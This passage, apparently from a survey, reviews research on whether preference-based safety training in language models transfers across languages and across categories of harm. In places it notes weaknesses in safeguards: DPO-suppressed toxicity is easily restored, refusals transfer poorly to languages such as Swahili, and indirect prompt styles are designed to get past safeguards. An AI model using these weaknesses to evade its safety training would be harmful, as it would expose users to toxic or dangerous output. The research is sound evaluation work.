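Im and Li extended the theory to incorrect labels in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*. They considered labels flipped at random with probability ε, and labels that become less reliable as the two answers get closer in quality. The new theory has one cluster of positive examples and one of negative examples, and it covers several relatives of DPO. For N training examples, the error on new examples stays below a fixed small bound as long as

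ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where γ measures how tight the clusters are and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. If C and γ were both 1, a dataset of 1,000 pairs could tolerate about 25% flipped labels and one of 100,000 pairs about 47%. Looser clusters reduce the tolerance, and at ε = ½ the labels contain no information and the expected error is 50%. This guarantee also applies only to new examples from the training distribution. More data can average out random mistakes in the labels, but it cannot supply a missing category.

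### Ranking an answer and writing it

A model can have high ranking accuracy on an unseen category without behaving differently there. For the chosen answer to become more probable than the rejected one, the margin must exceed β times the rejected answer's original lead in log-probability. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −60 and −40, that lead is 20, so at β = 0.1 the margin must exceed 2. At that margin, DPO gives updates on the pair about a quarter of their initial weight.

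Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that when the reference model gives the worse answer a higher probability, DPO rarely reverses the order. Using only the trained model's probabilities, they counted how often it gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested did so in fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset, or 54% after an adjustment for answer length. They adjusted for length because longer answers are less probable and better answers are often longer.

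Even if training reverses the model's ranking of two answers, what it writes may not change, because both answers may be very improbable. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148. If correct answers had a combined probability of one in a billion before training, they might still have only about one in 7 million afterwards. The model would then rank every pair correctly but almost never write a correct answer, much like the model that recognised Hamiltonian cycles.

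A model's behaviour can also change without any improvement in how it ranks answer pairs. Suppose a model learns one form of refusal from hacking prompts and then uses it on prompts about violence. If the labelled pairs about violence word their refusals differently, the implicit reward may rank them badly, as it did with the paraphrased statements of agreement, and the low score would hide the transfer. Testing several wordings of each answer would at least show whether the score depends on wording.

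Chen and colleagues compared their stricter measure of ranking accuracy with win rate, which depends on the answers the model generates. The two rose together early in training, while the model was still close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it had drifted too far from the reference. Ranking accuracy is therefore least reliable after heavy training, when the model's behaviour is also likely to have changed most.

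Testing whether safety training transfers from hacking to violence requires comparing the answers the model writes to prompts about violence before and after training. Ranking accuracy is enough for the narrower claim that the model can label or select answers in the new category. It can also help explain why transfer failed. If a model ranks refusals above compliant answers to prompts about violence but still complies, the preference has generalised to the new category but is not strong enough to change what the model writes.

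## English toxicity training tested in other languages

Training on English preference pairs can change what a model writes in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO on only English pairs to make six models less toxic, and compared their output in 17 languages before and after training. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

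The 24,576 pairs came from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote both continuations. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, while for the rejected one the researchers steered GPT-2 towards toxic text with a technique called PPLM. The two continuations therefore differ in how GPT-2 produced them as well as in toxicity. But a model that had learned only to avoid the quirks of steered text would probably not have become less toxic.

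For the test, Li and colleagues used RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Most test sets of this kind consist of translations, but RTP-LX also includes prompts written for a particular culture. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. A continuation counted as toxic at 0.5. The results are averages over the 17 languages:

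| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
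| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained them with QLoRA, which adjusts under 2% of the parameters. The smaller BLOOM model remained more toxic after QLoRA than after full training.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to another language model, so a rise suggests less fluent writing. It rose by between 13% and 37%, but this may overstate the loss of fluency, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words and a polite continuation of an insult is unexpected even when it is well written. Variety fell in the Llama models and Aya-23 but not in BLOOM. The larger BLOOM model's scores on three general benchmarks in four languages changed by less than one point.

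In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Arabic also had one of the smallest falls when Li and colleagues measured them as a percentage of the starting level.

### Internal units that several languages share

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to neurons in the model's MLP layers that respond to toxic content in many languages. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines which internal states activate it, and a value vector, which the neuron then adds to the state, making some next tokens more likely. For an internal state x, the neuron's activity is f(k·x), where f is a fixed function.

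To find the toxic units among mGPT's 196,608, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's internal state. They selected the 100 units whose value vectors aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction, then kept the 36 that were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

Several of the 36 value vectors promoted related words in more than one language. One raised the probability of "propaganda", "corrupt" and the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda. But the researchers could not assign a toxic theme to at least a dozen of the vectors.

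The units also responded to toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and their activity fell in all of them after English DPO. To check that the units affected the output, Li and colleagues directly lowered the units' activity in the original model, without DPO, and average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activity of four units linked to sexual content produced obscene continuations of harmless prompts in Chinese, French and Spanish.

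This account also explains why transfer varies between languages. English training will also change how the model handles a Spanish insult if the insult produces nearly the same internal state as its English translation. But if toxic Hindi text depends partly on other units, training on the English pairs will do little to change them.

The researchers compared each language's fall in toxicity with its accuracy on bilingual sentence retrieval. For 200 toxic prompts in each language, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar internal representation was the correct translation. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger percentage falls in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. Retrieval accuracy statistically accounts for between a third and three-fifths of the variation between languages in how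 much toxicity fell.

The correlation does not prove that similar representations cause transfer, because the four languages with the weakest transfer also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, which could affect transfer in other ways. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which used SFT instead of DPO, likewise found that transfer increased with a language's share of the pretraining data and with the similarity of its script.

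### Toxic units that remain after training

Before the multilingual study, Lee and colleagues had examined how DPO on the same pairs reduced toxicity in GPT-2. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the original vectors was above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Toxicity fell because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic units less.

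Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that lowering the activity of toxic units explains only a small part of DPO's effect. They took four models that had not undergone DPO and set the activity of 256 toxic units in each to its level after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. The resulting fall in toxicity was 24% as large as the fall from DPO itself in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

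Most of the effect came from small shifts in activity throughout the network. After training, slightly more than half of all units contributed less to toxicity, while the rest contributed more. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity into the original models, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in the other two models.

This weakens the explanation for transfer between languages. Li and colleagues themselves chose how far to lower the activity of the 36 units, so their intervention shows that doing so can reduce toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO worked mainly through those units. A better test would be to copy the units' activity after DPO into the original mGPT and measure toxicity in each language. Yang and colleagues did not study mGPT or languages other than English. Their result is still compatible with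 the broader idea that languages share internal features, because shifts spread over thousands of units could also affect several languages.

Both accounts suggest that the change is not very durable. Lee and colleagues returned GPT-2 to its original level of toxicity with a small intervention on the trained model. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and infer from the spread of the shifts that a disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring them back. Neither paper measured how much ordinary further training it would take to undo the change. A low toxicity score in Korean after English DPO is therefore good evidence about the model as it stands, but weaker evidence about how it would behave after more fine-tuning.

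### Refusals that transfer less reliably

Li and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found limited transfer between languages when models were trained to refuse malicious requests. Refusing may be harder to transfer than avoiding toxic language, because an insult often contains words that shared units can promote or suppress, while a request for help with fraud may contain no offensive words.

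Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusals in 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed most of the tendency to refuse. In every pair, the chosen answer refused a harmful request and the rejected one complied. The English-only run used 2,889 pairs, and the test had 1,400 new requests per language from the same 14 categories of harm. These are the percentages of harmful answers for some of the languages:

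| Test language | 8B, before → after English DPO | 70B, before → after English DPO | 70B after DPO on all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7 → 0.9 | 81.1 → under 0.1 | 0.0 |
| German | 26.2 → 1.7 | 49.8 → 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Slovak | 62.1 → 3.6 | 72.1 → 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 → 2.1 | 73.3 → 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Latvian | 53.9 → 6.2 | 57.3 → 7.5 | 1.1 |

The paper concludes that English training alone is not enough. The 70B results support this, since the model still gave harmful answers to almost a fifth of the Slovenian requests. But the run on all 12 languages also used 12 times as many pairs, so the last column does not show how much of the improvement came from the added languages and how much from the extra pairs.

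In the 70B model, training eliminated 97% of harmful answers in German and 73% in Slovenian. These figures are more informative than the share of the gain transferred, which is misleadingly lower for German (0.60) than for Slovenian (0.66). German had less room to improve because only 49.8% of its answers were harmful before training, but it ended with far fewer harmful answers than Slovenian.

Surprisingly, the smaller model did better in Slovenian. One likely reason is that it often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only DPO, the share of its answers in the prompt's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always answered in the prompt's language. A refusal in English is still safe, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to refuse in Slovenian.

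The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. In seven of the 11 other languages, training on English pairs led to fewer harmful answers than training on pairs in the test language. Transfer to English could be much worse. After training on Latvian, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of Latvian requests and 35% of English ones. English may be an unusually good source because it is the model's strongest language.

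On two toxicity benchmarks, one of them RTP-LX, the choice of training languages made little difference. Harmful output fell from roughly 20% to below 5% in every setup. This fits the idea that reductions in toxicity transfer more easily than refusals, although the low starting rates also limit how much the setups could differ.

### Swahili after training on four other languages

Adding a few languages does not guarantee transfer to the rest. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested it in ten languages. They also tested their own method, multilingual self-distillation (MSD), which uses the same four languages but no preference pairs. MSD teaches the model to answer a request as it would if it also saw the English version and reasoned in English. The results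 on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, were as follows:

| Language | Used in training? | Unsafe or invalid answers, before → after DPO | After MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% → 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% → 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% → 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% → 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% → 53.3% | 4.1% |

DPO transferred well to Korean and Javanese but poorly to Swahili. On a second set of requests, the Swahili rate rose slightly, from 65.2% to 68.2%. The MSD result shows that this model could learn to handle Swahili requests safely without Swahili training data, so the poor transfer was at least partly due to the training method. A language's presence in the training data did not by itself determine how much it improved, since Arabic improved far less than Korean.

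Qwen-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili was 94.9% both before and after DPO, but this result needs more caution because the test counts invalid answers as failures. Even after MSD the rate was 63.8%, and invalid answers made up 57.1 points of that. The model probably could not write usable Swahili, which is a different problem from being willing to help with a harmful request.

Internal measurements point to weak sharing in some languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, computed the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and safe prompts. They did this in English and in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then measured how much of the English difference reappeared in each:

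retained share = (d_English · d_other) / (d_English · d_English)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language moved the model's internal state as far along the English direction as harmful prompts in English do. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the main results, the share was below 10%, and in six of them it was negative for literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

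These figures describe internal states, not answers, so a low share does not prove that a model would comply. The exception, Swahili, also complicates any simple prediction, because Qin and colleagues found that DPO on a Llama model transferred worst to that language. Whether training uses the direction that languages share may matter more than the fact that they share it. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that training aimed at pathways shared between languages produced fewer harmful answers on average than standard preference methods, including DPO.

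Training in many more languages seems to help. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used 44 languages for safety training and 60 for testing. After training, harmful requests succeeded almost as rarely in the 16 held-out languages as in the training languages, with a difference of at most 1.2 points. Some of the training combined SFT with DPO, so the result does not isolate the effect of preference pairs.

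Most of these experiments test for the same kinds of harm as in training, but in a new language. Li and colleagues trained against toxic text and tested for toxic text, without separately measuring culture-specific toxicity. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same 14 categories of harm in training and testing. A model could pass either test even if its training did not generalise to a different kind of harm, or to hatred of a group that the training data never mentioned.

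## Cybercrime safety training tested on violence

Safety training on one kind of harm can make a model safer on another, but the effect depends heavily on the training method and the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues trained pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preference pairs about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. In OLMo, KTO raised the share of safe answers about violence from 48.22% to 76.49%, while ORPO lowered it to 42.67%.

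The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels 19 kinds of harm. The researchers selected about 12,300 cybercrime pairs that did not overlap with the violence category. In each pair, the chosen answer was the safer one. Training lasted four passes, with β = 0.1 for DPO and KTO. Some models first went through SFT on cybercrime data, while others went straight to preference training, which the paper calls direct alignment. Karouzos and colleagues released the first version of the paper in January 2026. It covered only summaries and helpfulness, and the safety test appears in a later version.

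The safety scores come from OpenAI's moderation system, which checked answers of at most 128 tokens for unsafe content. A refusal, a sensible warning and a paragraph of irrelevant text all count as safe. The scores also do not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions.

Besides the methods already described, the study included GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method related to PPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average:

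advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of four answers score 2 and the other two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, so the better answers have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1.

### How much of OLMo's improvement carried over

These are the safety scores for OLMo, with gains measured from the untrained model:

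| Training on cybercrime pairs | Cybercrime | Violence | Gap (points) | Gain on cybercrime | Gain on violence | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.94% | 48.22% | −12.28 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 55.20% | 58.12% | −2.92 | 19.26 | 9.90 | 0.51 |
| KTO | 74.52% | 76.49% | −1.97 | 38.58 | 28.27 | 0.73 |
| ORPO | 47.00% | 42.67% | +4.33 | 11.06 | −5.55 | −0.50 |
| SFT, then KTO | 65.74% | 61.56% | +4.18 | 29.80 | 13.34 | 0.45 |
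| SFT, then ORPO | 47.66% | 41.88% | +5.78 | 11.72 | −6.34 | −0.54 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.34% | 46.63% | −0.29 | 10.40 | −1.59 | −0.15 |

DPO improved OLMo's safety on cybercrime by 19.26 points and on violence by 9.90, so only about half of the gain transferred. The gap of −2.92 after DPO suggests complete transfer because OLMo ended up slightly safer on violence than on cybercrime, but it was already 12 points safer on violence before training. GRPO's gap was smaller, at −0.29, but its violence score fell slightly.

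PPO is the most extreme case. After SFT on a mixture of cybercrime and violence data and then PPO on the cybercrime pairs, OLMo scored 36.60% on cybercrime and 49.54% on violence. Neither score was more than 1.4 points from the untrained model's, yet the gap of −12.94 would put it far ahead of every model in the table.

OLMo also had less room to improve on violence, which can be accounted for by comparing the percentage reductions in flagged answers. DPO removed 30% of the flagged answers about cybercrime and 19% of those about violence. KTO removed 60% and 55%. By this measure, KTO's effect carried over almost completely and DPO's by about two-thirds. The exact amount of transfer therefore depends partly on how it is measured, but by every measure KTO transferred better than DPO, and ORPO made answers about violence less safe.

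### The same pairs in a different model

Llama began with a safety score of 38.40% on cybercrime and 32.90% on violence. Direct KTO raised the violence score to 70.50%, but KTO after SFT on cybercrime data raised it to only 35.50%. OLMo also scored higher with direct KTO (76.49%) than with SFT first (61.56%), but the difference was much smaller.

SFT and ORPO raised Llama's violence score, whereas the same recipe had lowered OLMo's. Llama scored 54.80% on cybercrime, a gain of 16.40 points, and 47.20% on violence, a gain of 14.30 points, so 0.87 of the improvement transferred. GRPO raised Llama's scores to 43.90% on cybercrime and 39.50% on violence, gains of 5.50 and 6.60 points, so the improvement was small but transferred fully.

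One possible explanation is that some of the chosen training answers are themselves harmful, because the labels only record which answer in a pair is safer. A method that imitates the chosen answers will then move the model towards their level of safety. ORPO imitates them through its SFT term, and the ORPO models in these comparisons all ended between 41% and 48% on violence. This was an improvement for Llama, which started at 33%, but a decline for OLMo, which started at 48%. Imitation could also explain why KTO did better without SFT beforehand. Running the moderation system on the chosen answers would be an easy way to check this.

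The results table gives one figure for each setting and does not show how results vary across random seeds. The 35-point difference between Llama's two KTO models is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may well be. For instance, OLMo's 1.59-point drop on violence with GRPO is best read as no change.

### Summaries where DPO and GRPO ended level

In the second test, the models learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, compared each summary with a human-written one, in random order. These are Llama's win rates:

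| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

DPO won 58.09% of the news comparisons and GRPO won 58.78%, so the news results don't support Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that DPO generalises poorly. They base that conclusion on DPO's gap, which is almost ten times GRPO's, but nearly all of the difference between the gaps comes from Reddit, where DPO did much better. A developer who cared only about news would have little reason to prefer either model, and one who also cared about Reddit would choose DPO.

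The SFT row helps separate the effect of the preference pairs from the effect of imitation. Starting from the SFT model, DPO added 30.30 points on Reddit and 22.02 on news, so about 0.73 of its gain transferred. GRPO added 3.00 and 22.71, a ratio of 7.6, and PPO lost 15.27 points on Reddit while gaining 23.62 on news. The ratios for GRPO and PPO don't mean much, but three different methods improved news summaries by about the same amount using only preferences about Reddit posts. It is unclear why PPO improved on news and got worse on the Reddit summaries it had trained on. In the original DPO paper, DPO did better than PPO on news, the opposite of the order here, so the ranking of these two methods does not seem stable.

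Conversely, a small gap between domains can mean that training had almost no effect, as happened with OLMo. After SFT and DPO on Reddit data, it scored 40.74% on Reddit and 41.70% on news, compared with 41.78% and 39.14% before any training. Adding news data to the SFT stage and then repeating DPO on the Reddit pairs raised the scores to 87.78% and 66.90%. The gap grew to 20.88 points, even though the model was much better in both domains.

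### Engineers answering questions about cooking

The third test used two Reddit forums from a public dataset of human preferences. The models trained on AskEngineers and answered questions from AskCulinary, so the format stayed the same while the subject changed. After SFT and DPO on engineering data, Llama's win rate rose from 54.59% to 60.73% on engineering and from 61.37% to 61.45% on cooking.

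Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the change of domain, and suggest that rewarded qualities such as clarity and directness transfer easily. The gains do not fit that description, since engineering answers improved by 6.14 points and cooking answers by 0.08. The gap between the two scores is small (−0.72 points) because engineering caught up with cooking. The training had no measurable effect on the helpfulness of cooking answers.

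Even the claim that the training did no harm depends on the judge. The ordinary instruction asked only which response was more helpful. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would work instead. The model trained on engineering data explained that the vegetables keep the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups. A model whose SFT data also included cooking answers wrote about stock, gravy and herbs. Both answers are coherent and give reasons, so a judge of helpfulness could easily approve of either.

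The researchers therefore wrote a second instruction, which told the judge to act as a culinary expert and assess whether each answer was accurate and useful, and whether it sounded like a professional cook, using ordinary kitchen terms and avoiding engineering jargon. This domain-aware judge revealed losses that the ordinary one had missed. The model had learned to give helpful answers in an engineer's style, and it kept that style when the subject changed to cooking.

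The seriousness of such a loss is debatable. A judge instructed to treat engineering jargon as a fault will find more of it, and a home cook may prefer an explanation of what the fat is doing to a list of herbs. A stricter judge can also lower every model's score. The loss is evidence about transfer only to the extent that it is larger for models trained on engineering than for models whose training included cooking answers.

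The study's check on the ordinary judge could not have revealed the problem. For each forum, three volunteers compared 60 pairs of answers. They agreed with the judge in 62% to 80% of cases, excluding ties, and with each other in 69% to 77% on average. That is reasonable agreement, but the volunteers needed no knowledge of cooking or engineering and answered the same general question about helpfulness, so they and the judge could have agreed because they overlooked the same thing.

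The moderation score in the safety test could similarly miss some errors. A model that learned a stock refusal from cybercrime pairs might tell someone who asks about hurting a relative that it cannot help with hacking. The answer would pass the filter even though the model had misunderstood the request. To find such errors, someone who knows the held-out category has to read at least a sample of the answers.

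### Synthetic pairs from the held-out category

A developer with no human preferences about violence could generate some with a larger model. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write three answers to each prompt from the target domain. In the safety test, they instructed it to decline harmful requests firmly but also offer safe alternatives and useful information. They paired each of its answers, as the chosen one, with the answer already in the dataset, as the rejected one. They then used these synthetic pairs for both SFT and preference training of the smaller models.

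KTO raised the violence score substantially, to 95.50% in Llama and 95.77% in OLMo. On news summaries, Llama reached 83.37% with SFT on the synthetic answers, compared with 58.09% with SFT and DPO on Reddit data. Adding DPO on the synthetic pairs reduced the figure to 78.50%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from copying a stronger model's summaries rather than comparing them with worse ones.

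The high win rates may partly reflect GPT-5-nano's existing bias toward the larger model's style. In a check on the synthetic pairs, it chose the larger model's news summary over the human-written one 96.5% of the time. A small model that learns to write such summaries is therefore almost certain to win most of its comparisons under the same judge.

These models also cannot be used to test transfer to violence or news, because they were trained on preferences from those categories. Only the test prompts were new, which is the easiest kind of "unseen". SFT on target-domain answers, without preference labels, is a milder form of the same exposure. Adding violence data to the SFT stage raised Llama's violence score after KTO from 35.50% to 64.10%. That result is useful to a developer, but it does not show whether preference training on cybercrime generalises to a category the model has not seen.

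However, the models trained only on synthetic pairs about violence provide an accidental test in the other direction, because they saw no pairs about cybercrime. After KTO, OLMo's cybercrime score rose from 35.94% to 99.78%, slightly higher than its violence score. ORPO and GRPO reached 99.41% and 99.78%. Transfer between two kinds of harm can therefore be almost complete in a 7-billion-parameter model. Direct KTO on the original cybercrime pairs had reached 76.49% on violence, so the quality and consistency of the chosen answers may matter more than their category. This comparison is only suggestive, because the direction of transfer also differs and a model that refuses everything would score close to 100%.

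A consistent teacher also makes its student repetitive. To measure this, the researchers had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and calculated how much the summaries differed in meaning. On a scale where 0 means all 16 have the same meaning, Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after SFT and DPO on Reddit data, and 0.07 after SFT and DPO on synthetic pairs. Low variety is not clearly a fault here, because summaries of the same article should have the same content.

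The similarity of the summaries across articles is more worrying. Llama used the same template for a review of food trends, a piece on tourism in the Greek islands and an explanation of football rules: what the article discusses, then what the author argues or advises, then a further recommendation. In every synthetic pair, the larger model had written the chosen answer and never the rejected one. Its habits therefore perfectly predicted the label, and the smaller model learned them along with whatever made the summaries good.

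### Whether fixed pairs make models brittle

DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from answers collected beforehand. PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores. Karouzos and colleagues argue that offline methods score highest in the trained domain but transfer poorly because they overfit to cues associated with it. They also suggest that exploration during online training helps keep a model's output varied.

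The argument is plausible. An offline method repeatedly raises the probability of particular texts about cybercrime or Reddit disputes, including features of those texts that are unrelated to quality. An online method can reward answers outside the dataset. But the reward model that scores these answers learned from the same source pairs, so it can pick up the same irrelevant features and pass them on to the fine-tuned model.

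*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an earlier paper sometimes cited in support of online training, found that RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially when test inputs were further from the training data, but produced less diverse outputs. It did not compare RLHF with DPO or KTO, so it does not show whether online training is better than learning from fixed pairs.

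The safety results do not divide between offline and online methods. The best violence scores after training on cybercrime pairs, 76.49% in OLMo and 70.50% in Llama, came from KTO, an offline method. GRPO, which is online, reached 46.63% and 39.50%. ORPO, also offline, lowered OLMo's score and raised Llama's. If fixed pairs were the main cause of brittleness, KTO should have scored lower than GRPO on violence, but it scored about 30 points higher in both models. DPO offers some support for that explanation, but only after SFT. Its gap in OLMo was 11.62 points with SFT beforehand and −2.92 without it, so fixed pairs alone cannot be responsible.

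The diversity scores also do not separate the online methods from the offline ones. After training on Reddit data, Llama's diversity of meaning was 0.35 with GRPO and 0.21 with PPO, which are online methods. With the offline methods, it was 0.41 (KTO), 0.32 (ORPO) and 0.24 (DPO). PPO had the lowest score, yet it also had the best news win rate among the models trained on Reddit data, so varied output does not appear to explain transfer.

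A simpler reason for the online methods' small gaps in these experiments is that they often changed performance in the trained domain very little. GRPO raised Llama's Reddit win rate by 3 points over SFT, while DPO raised it by 30. On cybercrime, GRPO improved Llama by 5.50 points. A model that gains little in the trained domain cannot develop a large gap. The learning rate was also higher for DPO (10⁻⁵) than for PPO and GRPO (10⁻⁶), although KTO's was lower still. A fairer comparison would stop each method when it reached the same score on cybercrime, perhaps 50%, and then compare the scores on violence.

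### A second comparison of the same methods

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared four of the same methods on new datasets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL. They trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. All four methods started from the same SFT model and used a mixture of general instructions and safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety tests used new prompts from that dataset, 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor.

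The safety measure was broader than the moderation score in the cybercrime study. It combined how often the model answered harmful requests, how often it refused harmless ones, and how harmless a judge model rated its answers, so a model could not get a perfect score by refusing everything. Human annotators agreed with the judge in 98.4% of the safety comparisons but only 63.2% of the conciseness comparisons.

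DPO and PPO scored highest on safety and dropped least on the new datasets, while ORPO was the weakest of the four methods and dropped sharply. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy in the new datasets. These rankings don't support the idea that online methods transfer better as a group, because DPO, which is offline, shared the lead on safety with PPO, which is online. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO inherits several limitations of SFT, which fits its poor results in OLMo but not its fairly good transfer in Llama-3.1-8B.

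KTO did best on violence in the cybercrime experiment but was not among the leaders on safety here. This apparent disagreement may be partly due to the starting point. KTO scored highest when applied directly to a pretrained model and did badly after SFT in Llama-3.1-8B, and Janiak and colleagues always applied it after SFT. The workshop study also kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, whereas the cybercrime pairs could contain two answers harmful to different degrees. DPO may benefit most from the clearer contrast, because it can fail badly on pairs of similar answers.

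Janiak and colleagues also measure generalisation by the gap, but their scoring adds another problem. They score each model by the share of its answers that a judge rates at least as good as a reference answer. The references for the familiar safety prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the references for BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, people corrected them, and the same model then judged the answers. If it favours its own style, every trained model will look worse on the new datasets, and the gap will include that bias. Comparisons between methods on the same dataset are less affected, because every method is scored against the same references.

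Only the cybercrime experiment kept violence out of the preference data and then tested the model on it. The workshop results are evidence about new collections of prompts, not new categories of harm, because the researchers did not remove any category from the training pairs. BeaverTails is a sibling project of PKU-SafeRLHF, and a model could do well on it by applying what it had learned about violence to other requests about violence.

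## Hate-speech refusals tested on a group left out of training

A model may refuse hateful requests about one minority and fulfil similar requests about another. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, measured such differences in 14 models, then used DPO to make one of them, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, safer. After training on preference pairs about other groups, the model gave safe answers to 73% of hateful requests about Native Americans, up from 32%. But the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored higher.

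### Unequal protection in 14 models

The audit used 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese that each tried to elicit hateful text about one of 16 groups. There were about 2,000 prompts per group in each language in which that group was covered. The researchers had a large model, Qwen-3-235B, work statements from two hate-speech collections into invented scenarios, each written in one of four indirect styles meant to get past a model's safeguards. They tested 12 open models and two commercial ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. All 14 are now old.

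The main measure is the defence rate:

defence rate = number of answers judged safe / number of prompts

Three large language models judged each answer by majority vote. To check the panel, three human experts labelled 2,112 answers, roughly half of them refusals. The panel agreed with the experts in 90.5% of cases. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen-3-235B alone was just as accurate, but the researchers preferred a panel because a single judge might be biased towards answers like its own.

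Within one model, the defence rate varied by up to 42% (presumably percentage points) depending on the group. These are the average deviations from the overall defence rate, in percentage points, for the groups covered in both languages:

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
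| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| People with disabilities | −8.05 | −4.07 |

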